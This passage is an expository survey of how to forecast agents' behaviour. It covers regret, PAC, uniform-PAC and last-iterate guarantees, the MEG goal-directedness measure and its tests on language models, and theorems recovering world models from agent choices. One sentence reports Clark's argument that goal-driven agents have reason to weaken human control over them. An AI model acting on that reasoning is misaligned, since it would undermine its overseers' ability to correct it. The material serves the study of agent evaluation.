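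The contemporaneous definition also has a gap when players randomise. In another of the paper's examples, a player has two actions, one of which is worth 1 more than the other whatever the opponent does. Choosing the worse action one time in 100 loses 0.01 on average, so this player meets the definition with a tolerance of 0.01. But an exact optimiser would never choose the worse action in any game with payoffs within 0.005 of the original. This is the ε/Δ allowance for serious mistakes from the first section.

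In a finite game, once ε is small enough, the two definitions select the same non-randomised strategies, all of them exact equilibria. For the prisoners' dilemma, ε must be below 0.006 with 101 periods and below 0.000035 with 201. Knowing that an agent is "nearly optimal" is therefore of little help to forecasters unless they also know that ε is this small.

In some infinite games, an ex ante equilibrium can allow a large loss at one moment however small the tolerance is. Mailath and colleagues describe a pot of money that grows just fast enough to cancel the players' discounting. Each period, either player can take half the pot and end the game, but if both do so at once, they each pay 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.01, an ex ante equilibrium can have both players wait until period 77 and then take the money together. A player who took it one period earlier would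 gain 0.475 at that moment, but less than 0.01 as valued from the start. A smaller tolerance only makes the date later. Under the contemporaneous definition, somebody takes the money in the first period for any tolerance below 0.475.

Which definition fits a real agent depends on why the agent falls short of the optimum. The ex ante version suits players who commit to a strategy in advance and can't revise it, or who don't look ahead. Mailath and colleagues find it odd to assume that players can calculate their payoffs to within ε yet overlook that their opponent will want to defect at the end. Their own version also has a problem, because a player who has calculated enough to confirm that its strategy is within ε of the best could choose the best one instead.

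They also consider players who evolved their behavior instead of calculating it. Selection might stop short of the optimum when the remaining differences in payoff are small. But it would act on total payoffs, which supports the ex ante version and so allows the large late mistake. The same reasoning should apply to a computer program that engineers select by its total score.

### Why a regret bound allows endless severe mistakes

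Learning algorithms work through many episodes, each of which might be one patient's course of treatment. The algorithm can revise its policy between patients. Let Lₖ be the regret of the policy it uses in episode k, measured from the start of that episode. Cumulative regret is the total so far:

R(T) = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T

A good algorithm keeps this total growing no faster than about √T, so its average regret per episode falls towards zero.

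A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee limits the number of episodes with Lₖ above a chosen accuracy ε, rather than the total loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure probability, that number stays below a fixed limit however long the algorithm runs.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, argue that neither PAC nor regret guarantees are good enough when the stakes are high. Cumulative regret, like the average that policies A and C shared, can be the same for a few severe mistakes as for many small ones. In drug treatment, a doctor would want to distinguish rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects. Dann et al. add that even an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

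Their proof constructs such an algorithm. As a simple example, suppose an algorithm uses the best policy in every episode except those with square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), where it uses a policy that loses 1. These bad episodes become rarer but never stop, and cumulative regret after T episodes never exceeds √T. After a million episodes, the average regret is only 0.001, but 1,000 patients have had the worst treatment, including the millionth.

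A PAC guarantee would rule this out, but it allows an algorithm to lose ε/2 in every episode forever. Many PAC algorithms do something like this because they stop learning once they are accurate enough. The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad the permitted mistakes are.

Learning requires repeating some mistakes. Dann and colleagues prove that, even with only two treatments to choose from, no algorithm can both keep its expected regret growing more slowly than T and satisfy a PAC guarantee for small ε. Suppose an algorithm stops trying the treatment that looks worse. That treatment could actually be the better one and have produced the same early results by chance, in which case the algorithm would give the wrong treatment forever. To keep expected regret low whichever treatment is better, the algorithm must keep trying both indefinitely. A PAC algorithm can stop doing so because it accepts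 a probability δ of settling permanently on the wrong treatment.

### Counting mistakes of every size

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, uniform-PAC, which limits the number of episodes that lose more than ε, for every ε at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the limit is 100/ε², for example, at most 400 episodes lose more than 0.5 and at most 10,000 lose more than 0.1. An algorithm with this guarantee can't keep losing ε/2 forever, because the guarantee also limits how many episodes lose more than ε/4. With the same probability, its policies converge to optimal ones.

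The guarantee also limits cumulative regret. Suppose at most C/ε² episodes lose more than ε, and rank the episodes from worst to mildest. If the k-th worst loses ℓ, then k episodes lose at least ℓ, so k can't exceed C/ℓ², and ℓ is at most √(C/k). Adding up these limits for T episodes gives

R(T) ≤ √C × (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T) ≤ 2√(CT)

The paper's theorem allows extra logarithmic factors and smaller terms, but the rate is the same √T that a good regret bound provides. The algorithm that fails on square numbers shows that the conversion doesn't work in reverse.

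Many earlier algorithms with good regret bounds don't satisfy uniform-PAC. They are optimistic, meaning they add a bonus to the estimated value of actions they have seldom tried. While an action goes untried, its bonus slowly grows until the algorithm tries the action again, however poor its past results. Dann and colleagues designed an algorithm whose bonus depends on how often it has tried the action and doesn't grow with the total number of episodes, and they proved that this algorithm is uniform-PAC.

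### Limits on every episode

Uniform-PAC limits how many severe mistakes an algorithm makes, but any of them can come late. In the example above, an algorithm could save some of its 400 episodes with a loss above 0.5 until after the millionth. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, object to this because in a clinical trial, patients who enrol later should get better treatment as data accumulate. They propose a limit on each episode separately. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode k satisfies

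Lₖ ≤ F(k)

where F eventually shrinks as k grows. They prove that F can't shrink faster than about 1/√k in general. An algorithm that achieves this rate also has nearly the best possible uniform-PAC and regret bounds.

Again the reverse isn't true. Liu and colleagues proved that in some problems lil'UCB, an optimistic algorithm with a nearly optimal uniform-PAC bound, still makes a mistake of order k^(−1/4) at a late round k. Ignoring constants, that is a loss of 0.1 in round 10,000, compared with a best achievable limit of 0.01. Elimination algorithms achieve the better rate because they permanently drop an option once the data show that it is very unlikely to be the best.

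The strength of elimination algorithms is also a risk, because one that wrongly drops the best option never tries it again. The limits hold with probability 1 − δ, and in the remaining cases the error can be permanent. Liu and colleagues also note that optimistic algorithms typically lose less at first and fall behind only later. Their method for tasks with several steps has to consider every policy that doesn't randomise. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such policies, so the method is not practical.

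Another approach is for the algorithm to bound its possible loss before each episode. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2018) designed algorithms that output an upper bound on their regret for the coming episode and a range for their expected total reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, all these bounds and ranges are correct. An algorithm could meet that condition by always outputting the largest possible loss, so the definition also limits either the sum of the regret bounds or how often they can be large.

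These certificates can take account of the next patient's background, which the algorithm sees before it issues one. An algorithm usually learns to treat common kinds of patients first and may do much worse with an unusual one, so a doctor can take over if the certified loss is too high. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends using a policy only when its certificate is below the loss that users can tolerate. But the certificate covers only the expected result, so an individual patient may still do badly by chance.

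The table compares these guarantees after a million episodes, for losses between 0 and 1. The figures for the first four are examples. The regret bound always holds here, but each of the other guarantees can fail with probability δ.

| Guarantee | Share of the first million episodes that could lose more than 0.5 | Most the next episode could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Regret: R(T) is at most √T | 0.2% | 1 |
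| PAC: at most 10,000 episodes lose more than 0.1 | 1% | 1 |
| Uniform-PAC: at most 100/ε² episodes lose more than ε, for every ε | 0.04% | 1 |
| Last-iterate: episode k loses at most 10/√k | 0.04% | 0.01 |
| Certificate | Depends on the figures announced | The figure announced for that episode |

Regret, PAC and uniform-PAC bounds support forecasts about an episode drawn at random from the whole run. They don't support the same forecast about the next episode, because the algorithm's schedule of experiments may determine when bad episodes occur. The uniform-PAC and last-iterate examples allow the same number of severe mistakes, but the last-iterate guarantee confines them to the first 400 episodes.

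### Learning against an opponent, and from rare starting points

In games, averages can be even more misleading. Suppose a player in matching pennies shows heads in every odd round and tails in every even one. The average strategy is half heads and half tails, which no opponent can exploit, but an opponent who notices the pattern wins every round. Many standard results about learning in two-player games are about average strategies, and the strategy a player uses in a given round may be far from the average.

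*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why convergence of the current strategy is harder to guarantee than low regret. Low regret requires a good strategy in most rounds, but convergence requires a reasonably good one in every round, so the algorithm has less room to experiment.

*The Harder Path* (2026) compares how quickly the average and current strategies can approach equilibrium when players see only their own payoffs. After T rounds, the average strategy's error can shrink at a rate of T^(−1/2), but the current strategy's can shrink no faster than T^(−1/4) under the paper's measure of error. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the faster rate and 100 million at the slower one. The current strategy is slower because, as one player nears equilibrium,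 the other player's options become almost equally good, so it takes longer to learn which is better. Hait and colleagues show that if players can also see each other's actions, the current strategy can reach the faster rate too.

A limit on the loss in every episode may still be an ex ante measure within each episode, because the loss may be averaged over the situations in which the episode can begin. In Liu and colleagues' definition for tasks with several steps, Lₖ is averaged over starting states, so a small limit allows a large loss on a rare kind of patient.

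Some results avoid averaging over starting states. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives a bound that holds from every starting state in games where play moves between states. The proof assumes that play reaches the states often enough, whatever strategies the players use. This assumption excludes states that learning almost never visits, where an average would be least informative.

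## Scoring a goal by how well it predicts behaviour

Regret measures what an agent loses, so a forecaster has to infer the agent's actions from its losses. An observer can also score forecasts of those actions directly. The observer states a goal, derives from it a probability for each action in each state, and checks how much probability the forecast gave to the actions the agent took. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of this kind, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what the system does.

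### From a goal to a forecast

The running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where the cheese is before moving left or right. The candidate goal is a utility function that equals 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

If the forecast were that the mouse always heads for the cheese, a single wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore derive a whole family of policies from the goal, one for each level of average utility that a mouse could attain. Each is the most random policy (the one with the highest entropy) that attains its level, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

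P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of a in s)

The policy chooses at random when the rationality parameter β is 0, and concentrates on the best action as β rises. With two actions, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(β × the action gap of the worse one), so the forecast is most confident in states where a mistake would lose the most value. In longer tasks the formula is similar, but the value of each action also accounts for the policy's later random choices.

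The score compares the best-fitting member of the family with random choice among n actions:

MEG = max over β of E[ log P(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

In a task with several decisions, the score is the sum of the terms. It is measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. An agent that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always takes the better of two actions scores 1 bit per decision. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy does so too, and the score is 0.28 bits.

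A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative and a strongly negative β predicts the fleeing mouse perfectly. The score reflects how unlikely the agent's results are to be an accident, and a mouse is as unlikely to always miss the cheese by chance as to always find it. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying the score by −1 for agents that do worse than random would separate the two cases, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity. A forecaster has to know the sign of β as well as the score, since agents with the same score can behave in opposite ways.

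Ties lower the score. If two of four actions are equally good, the forecast gives each of them 50%, so an optimal agent scores 1 bit out of a possible 2, even if it picks the same one every time.

### One rare state in 10,000

Like the regret formula in the first section, the score weights each state by how often the agent's policy reaches it, so a rare state has very little effect on the score.

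Suppose that every state offers two actions and the forecast always gives a probability of 0.99 to the one that serves the goal. A correct forecast then scores log₂(0.99/0.5) = 0.9855 bits and a wrong one scores log₂(0.01/0.5) = −5.644 bits. An agent that always serves the goal has an average score of 0.9855. If it does the opposite in one rare state that makes up one decision in 10,000, the average becomes

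0.9999 × 0.9855 + 0.0001 × (−5.644) = 0.9848

Every forecast for the rare state is wrong, and confidently so, but the score has fallen by less than a tenth of one percent.

A hit rate, which counts how often the more probable action occurs, would fall from 100% to 99.99%. The log score is more sensitive because a wrong forecast scores 6.6 bits lower than a right one, and this gap grows with confidence. It is 13.3 bits at a probability of 0.9999 and infinite at complete certainty. But for any forecast short of certainty, the average falls by this gap multiplied by the rare state's share of decisions. For one state in 10,000 to lower the average by 0.1 bits, the forecast would have to give the agent's action there a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

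The average score also doesn't show where the errors occur. An agent that errs at random once in 10,000 decisions gets the same score, 0.9848, as the one that always fails in the rare state. An agent that errs at random 1% of the time, which is exactly the rate the forecast implies, scores only 0.919.

Scoring the rare state separately would reveal the failure after a handful of observations, because the forecast scores −5.6 bits per decision there, much worse than random guessing. But the observer must know which state to score separately and must have seen the agent in it.

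### What the best fit hides

MEG uses whichever β fits best, so its forecast isn't fixed at 0.99. MacDermott and colleagues show that as β increases, the score changes at a rate equal to the agent's average utility minus the forecast policy's. The agent affects this rate only through its average utility, and every agent scores 0 at β = 0, so two agents with the same average utility in the same task have the same MEG for that goal. For agents that do better than random, MEG is therefore average regret on a different scale. Policies A, B and C from the first section, which all had an average regret of 0.001, would get identical scores if they faced the same decisions.

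Like average regret, MEG can be sensitive to a rare state if the stakes there are high enough. The table gives the score of an agent that always takes the worse action in one state in 10,000, depending on how large the gap is in that state compared with the others.

| Gap in the rare state, relative to other states | Probability that the best-fitting forecast gives the better action in other states | MEG, in bits per decision |
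|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.9999 | 0.9985 |
| 100 times as large | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 times as large | 0.50 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent loses as much in the rare state as it gains elsewhere by choosing better than at random. But a rare state that matters a great deal to people and only a little under the candidate goal would be in the first row, where the score is almost perfect.

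### Goals against reflexes

A goal can easily predict behaviour better than the assumption that the agent chooses at random. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) instead compared goals with a simple kind of mechanism. They moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and tested which of two descriptions better predicted its path. In the "agent" description, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it, except for occasional errors. In the "device" description, it reacts only to its last move and whatever is in the square in front of it, also with some errors. Each description starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities as the triangle moves.

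The table gives each path's surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the description assigned to that path. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
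| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as necessary still counted as an agent, by odds of almost 100,000 to one, because its moves would have been even harder to describe as reflexes than as pursuit of a goal. The formula tolerates rare exceptions too. In Orseau and colleagues' formula for agents, a single wrong choice among 10,000 two-way decisions makes the goal description 10,000 times less probable, a drop of 13 bits, but it would still lead random choice by more than 9,900 bits.

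Orseau and colleagues describe the resulting probability as subjective, because it depends on which goals and devices the observer considers and the prior probability they assign to each. For example, a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. But the only goals considered were the four balloons, so the comparison did not include the goal of avoiding walls.

### Changed environments

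MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to walk from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff along the top edge, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. They computed one score for the real reward and another by using a neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behaviour. Both scores are totals over a whole run, in natural-log units.

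In one experiment, the agent sometimes moved at random. When 10% of its moves were random, the real reward scored 2.4 and the fitted reward 26.1, so the fitted reward predicted the agent's behaviour far better than the reward it was actually pursuing. At 50% the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at 90% both were close to zero. A likely reason for the gap is that the real reward heavily penalises random steps near the cliff, so predictions based on it give those steps a low probability, while the fitted reward need not include that penalty.

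The other experiment changed the environment by widening the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the real reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. The fitted score stayed between 32 and 36. Optimal agents kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than the real one predicted their behaviour better.

For each width, MacDermott and colleagues computed a new optimal policy and scored it on the states that policy visited. Neither experiment tested whether a goal fitted in one environment would predict the same agent's behaviour in another. The researchers acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only under the conditions of the test. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. Intervening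 on the environment might help separate an agent's true goal from one that merely coincides with it during the test, but they leave this to future work.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that such forecasts can fail even for an optimal agent whose goal the observer knows. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both on its usual patients, 40% of whom have good blood pressure. Some new patients also take a drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. An observer has seen how the treatments work for people whose blood pressure was already good. But the other 60% might respond differently once the drug has improved their blood pressure, and the observer can't tell from the data how the AI expects them to respond.

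With utility between 0 and 1, the AI might think treatment 1 is better than treatment 0 by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4, so the observer can't rule out either choice. In this example that range has width 2(1 − p), where p is the share of observed patients who already had the condition that the drug now imposes. If p were one in 10,000, the range would cover almost every possible value from −1 to 1, and the observer could learn almost nothing about a perfect optimiser's next choice from its past behaviour.

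### Attempts with language models

MEG requires the observer to decide which outcomes a goal could be about, which is awkward when the agent is a language model. If the candidate goals may refer to the agent's own actions, every policy that doesn't randomise gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards whatever the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model by the text it outputs would be uninformative. Researchers have mostly used small tasks with outcomes outside the text.

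In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate grids to a goal square and compared its moves with optimal ones. Rotating or reflecting the grids did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key, 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

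They then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Forecasts based on the goal square alone would score well on average here but miss an obvious pattern in the errors. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, a preference that the goal can't explain.

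The closest method to MEG for a language model is in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, by Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026). They studied the same model in a similar grid with a key and a door, and used the same exponential formula to turn values into probabilities. They estimated the value of each square from the model's internal activity rather than from a stated goal, choosing the values that made the model's actual moves most probable. On held-out data, the resulting forecasts were right 29.2% of the time when the model had to answer at once and 45.2% of the time after it had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing among the four moves.

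These hit rates are low given how often Arghal and colleagues found that the model moved optimally. Okcu and colleagues' forecasts compare only the squares one step away, and their method did substantially better when they fitted it to an optimal planner's moves. A poor score can therefore result from how the observer represents the goal, as well as from the agent's lack of one.

It can also result from a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove this factor by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

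(average result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

They estimated a model's abilities from separate subtasks, such as measuring the height of a block, and then gave it a larger task that combined them, such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed. Unlike in MEG, a model that does worse than random gets a negative score. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because the models took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. The score is also a ratio of average results, so it gives a rare kind of task no more weight than MEG does.

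Preferences that researchers elicit directly from a model may not predict its behaviour any better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that measured preferences did not turn into incentives for behaviour across a range of recent models, although other settings or later models might differ. A later section discusses whether language models' failures in more dangerous settings follow from any single goal.

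### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are easier to answer than others. They point out that if the grid has no cheese, every path is equally good for a cheese-seeking mouse, so wandering at random is optimal. The same is true if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG gives every policy a score of 0 in such cases because the agent can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise this for the missing cheese but say that the black hole case depends on how the observer formalises the problem. A score of 0 seems reasonable in both cases if it means that the behaviour provides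 no evidence of the goal.

Their objection about granularity is harder to dismiss. A mouse that always goes to the cheese might want this particular piece, any cheese, any food or something yellow. All these goals predict the same moves if the test contains only one piece of yellow cheese, so they get the same score. Language models have the same problem at a higher level of abstraction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* mentions "reduce training loss" as an obvious candidate goal, but compares it to saying that animals aim to maximise their genetic fitness, which animals don't think about.

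MEG is also harder to calculate when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. The diagram of causes that MEG relies on then contains a loop, and the usual calculation no longer works. Methods from game theory can handle the loop, but they require assumptions about what the mice know and whether they cooperate, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

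Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a classifier on the internal activity of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. It could distinguish versions trained on feedback about a few words from versions trained on feedback about every word, which they treat as a rough stand-in for more and less goal-directed systems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks. A classifier given only the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, because their classifier used activity instead of weights and looked for a different distinction.

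One reply is that the score was never meant to be independent of the observer's choices. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that measures like MEG make the interpretation explicit, because they are relative to a stated goal or set of goals. They show that maximising some utility function approximates the behaviour well, but not that this function is the agent's own. Two observers who agree on the goal, the possible actions and the test conditions will compute the same MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in practice if users state the assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings, but they would rather study goal-directed behaviour in realistic simulations with several agents.

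The two sides therefore agree that the score is relative to a goal, and disagree mainly about how much that matters. It matters little to Clark, who argues that agents with almost any settled goal have a reason to weaken human control over them. It matters more to a forecaster who wants to know what an agent will do in a particular unusual state. If "reach the cheese" and "reach something yellow" have the same score, the forecaster needs a test with white cheese and a yellow ball, and has to look at that result separately because averaging it with the others would hide it.

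## Recovering an agent's picture of the world from its average success

To predict an agent's action from its goal, a forecaster must also know what the agent expects each action to lead to. A mouse that wants cheese but is wrong about where the cheese is will head the wrong way. Forecasters often assume that a successful agent knows how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that partly supports this assumption. If an agent does well enough on a wide enough set of multi-step goals, an observer can reconstruct an accurate model of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

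The model is a list of transition probabilities, each giving the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. In the theorem, the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in and doesn't randomise. A goal is a list of things to bring about in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth n is the length of the longest list. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

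P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest achievable P(success))

So δ is the agent's worst-case regret over this set of goals, as a fraction of the best achievable success rate.

### Either-or goals

Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a button is to turn on a green light. The observer gives a robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm, then press the button 50 times and get green at most k times, or it can raise its right arm, then press the button 50 times and get green more than k times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these options, so the observer only needs to see which arm it raises.

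If the true probability is 0.3, the robot has a 55% chance of getting green more than 14 times, but only a 43% chance of getting it more than 15 times. An optimal robot therefore raises its right arm for every k up to 14 and its left arm from 15 on. The observer increases k until the robot switches arms, then divides that k by the number of presses to get 15/50 = 0.3. A robot with a regret of at most 0.04 on each goal would also have to switch at 15, because switching at 14 would lower its chance of success by 19%.

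In general, a robot with some regret may switch a little early or late, but only where the two options have comparable chances. This range of k grows with the square root of the number of presses, so as a fraction of the presses it shrinks. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ of a transition probability p satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each press adds two steps to the goal (get to the button and press it, then get the required light), and raising an arm adds one, so a goal with 50 presses has a depth of 101.

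The bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, for any δ below 1. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must therefore encode an accurate model if it can do this for very deep goals. For single-step goals, an optimal agent's choices put no limit on the probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to.

The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains this information, but the agent need not use it to plan. An agent may also know more than the method recovers, for example if it has a good model but plans badly.

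### Maximum regret on some goals, small errors on average

A realistic agent may do very well on most goals and fail completely on a few. Its worst-case regret would then be 1, which makes the bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested whether their approach still works for such agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The test used a simpler version of the method, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

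The agents had a regret of 1 on some goals, regardless of their experience or the depth of the goals. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average.

| Steps of experience | Average error, goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

More experienced agents could also handle deeper goals with an average regret of 0.04 or less. As that depth increased, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem.

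The worst case was uninformative here partly because the measure is harsh. Suppose a robot must get either 100 green lights in a row or 100 lights in a row that aren't green, and the true probability of green is 0.48. A robot that believes it is 0.52 will try for the green lights and have a regret of 0.9997, although its belief is off by only 0.04 and even the better option would have succeeded less than once in 10²⁸ attempts.

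Most of the error remaining at 10,000 steps probably came from the agents' own beliefs. They had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a 20% probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. Deeper goals can't remove that kind of error, which would explain why the last two columns are almost identical.

All the agents in the experiment learned an explicit model and planned with it, so there was a model to recover. The results support the extraction method, but they can't show that low average regret forces an agent to have a model, which limits them as evidence for the theorem.

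Nayebi later proved a result of that kind. The observer picks transitions and values of k at random, with equal odds, and the agent's regret averages at most δ̄ over the resulting either-or goals. With N trials per goal, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√N + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), and the observer may choose any γ between 0 and ½. Unlike the worst-case bound, this one doesn't shrink to zero as the goals get deeper. Since c is always below 1, an average regret of 0.04 leaves a possible average error of at least 0.04, however large N is.

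That remainder reflects a real possibility, since an agent could be right about 96% of transitions and completely wrong about the other 4%, and still have an average regret of at most 0.04.

### Rare transitions

The worst-case bound has a weakness of its own when a transition is improbable. With a depth of 101 and a regret of 0.04, it gives these limits:

| True probability | Largest possible error | Error as a multiple of the probability |
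|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.0046 | 4.6 |

The absolute error falls as the transition becomes rarer, but its probability falls faster. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that has any regret, or can handle goals only up to some finite depth, may not have to learn some low-probability transitions.

For example, suppose the button also gives off sparks once in 1,000 presses. The chance of no sparks in 50 presses is 95%, so an optimal robot always bets on "at most k", even when k is zero. A robot that thinks sparks are impossible would make the same bets, and so would a robot that thinks they occur once in 75 presses. Both have zero regret on all of these goals, and the observer estimates zero for both. To distinguish a probability of 0.001 from zero in this way, the observer would need goals with at least 693 presses,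 or a depth of 1,387. For a one-in-a-million event, the number of presses rises to about 693,000.

Average error also hides the problem, because a robot that treats the sparks as impossible has an error of only 0.001, which would hardly change any average in the table of experimental results.

A different bet can expose such a mistake much more easily. Suppose the environment also contains a fair coin, and the robot must choose between trying to get sparks on one press and trying to throw eight heads in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 256. The robot that expects sparks once in 75 presses will choose the button, giving it a regret of 0.74. The robot that thinks sparks are impossible would make a similar mistake if the alternative were twelve heads in a row. A regret limit of 0.04 over a set that includes both bets would rule out both robots.

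A worst-case limit can force an agent to know about a rare event only if the stated set of goals includes bets whose outcomes depend on that event. An observer who never thought of sparks might not include any such bets. Nayebi likewise points out that performance can't force an agent to represent distinctions that its goals never test.

Nayebi also analyses bets against a lottery with known odds, which work much like the bets against the coin. If the observer uses K lotteries with evenly spaced odds and the agent's average regret is δ̄, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). Even with an unlimited number of lotteries, an average regret of 0.001 allows a typical error of about 0.045, which is 45 times the probability of sparks.

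### Forecasting an agent with a wrong picture

Suppose the robot gains 1 by using the button instead of a slower control, but loses 5,000 if there are sparks. The expected loss from sparks is 5 per press, so a forecaster who assumes that the robot knows the true odds will predict that it uses the slower control. If the robot thinks sparks are impossible, it will press the button.

Now suppose the penalty for sparks is only 500, or 0.5 per press on average. Pressing is the better choice, but the robot that expects sparks once in 75 presses will avoid the button. In both cases the forecaster is right about the robot's goal but wrong about its beliefs.

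The mistake can also mislead the forecaster about the robot's goal. Someone who sees the robot press the button may conclude that avoiding sparks isn't part of its goal, and wrongly predict that it would ignore them even if it had the correct odds.

One remedy is to replace the true environment in the forecast with the agent's own picture of it. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover this picture, whether or not it is correct, if the agent is nearly optimal according to it. The forecaster can then work out which action would look best to the agent. But the method has the same limit on rare events. With 50 presses, it returns zero if the agent believes the chance of a spark is below about 1.4%, as both robots do.

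Even if the agent's picture of the original environment is perfect, its choices in a changed one can still be hard to predict. In the medical example from the previous section, where a drug gives all the new patients good blood pressure, Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out one of the two treatments. Utility is again between 0 and 1, and p is the share of observed patients who already had good blood pressure. Among those patients, one treatment's average utility must exceed the other's by more than (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.9, a lead of just over 0.11 is enough. If p is one half or less, no lead is large enough, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

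### Random policies, hidden states and simpler goals

The original theorem covers only agents that don't randomise and can see everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions. With a random policy, the observer looks at which first move is more likely instead of which one the agent makes. The regret must be below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin on every either-or goal has a regret of at most ½ and its choices carry no information about the world. For N trials, the new bound is

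|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

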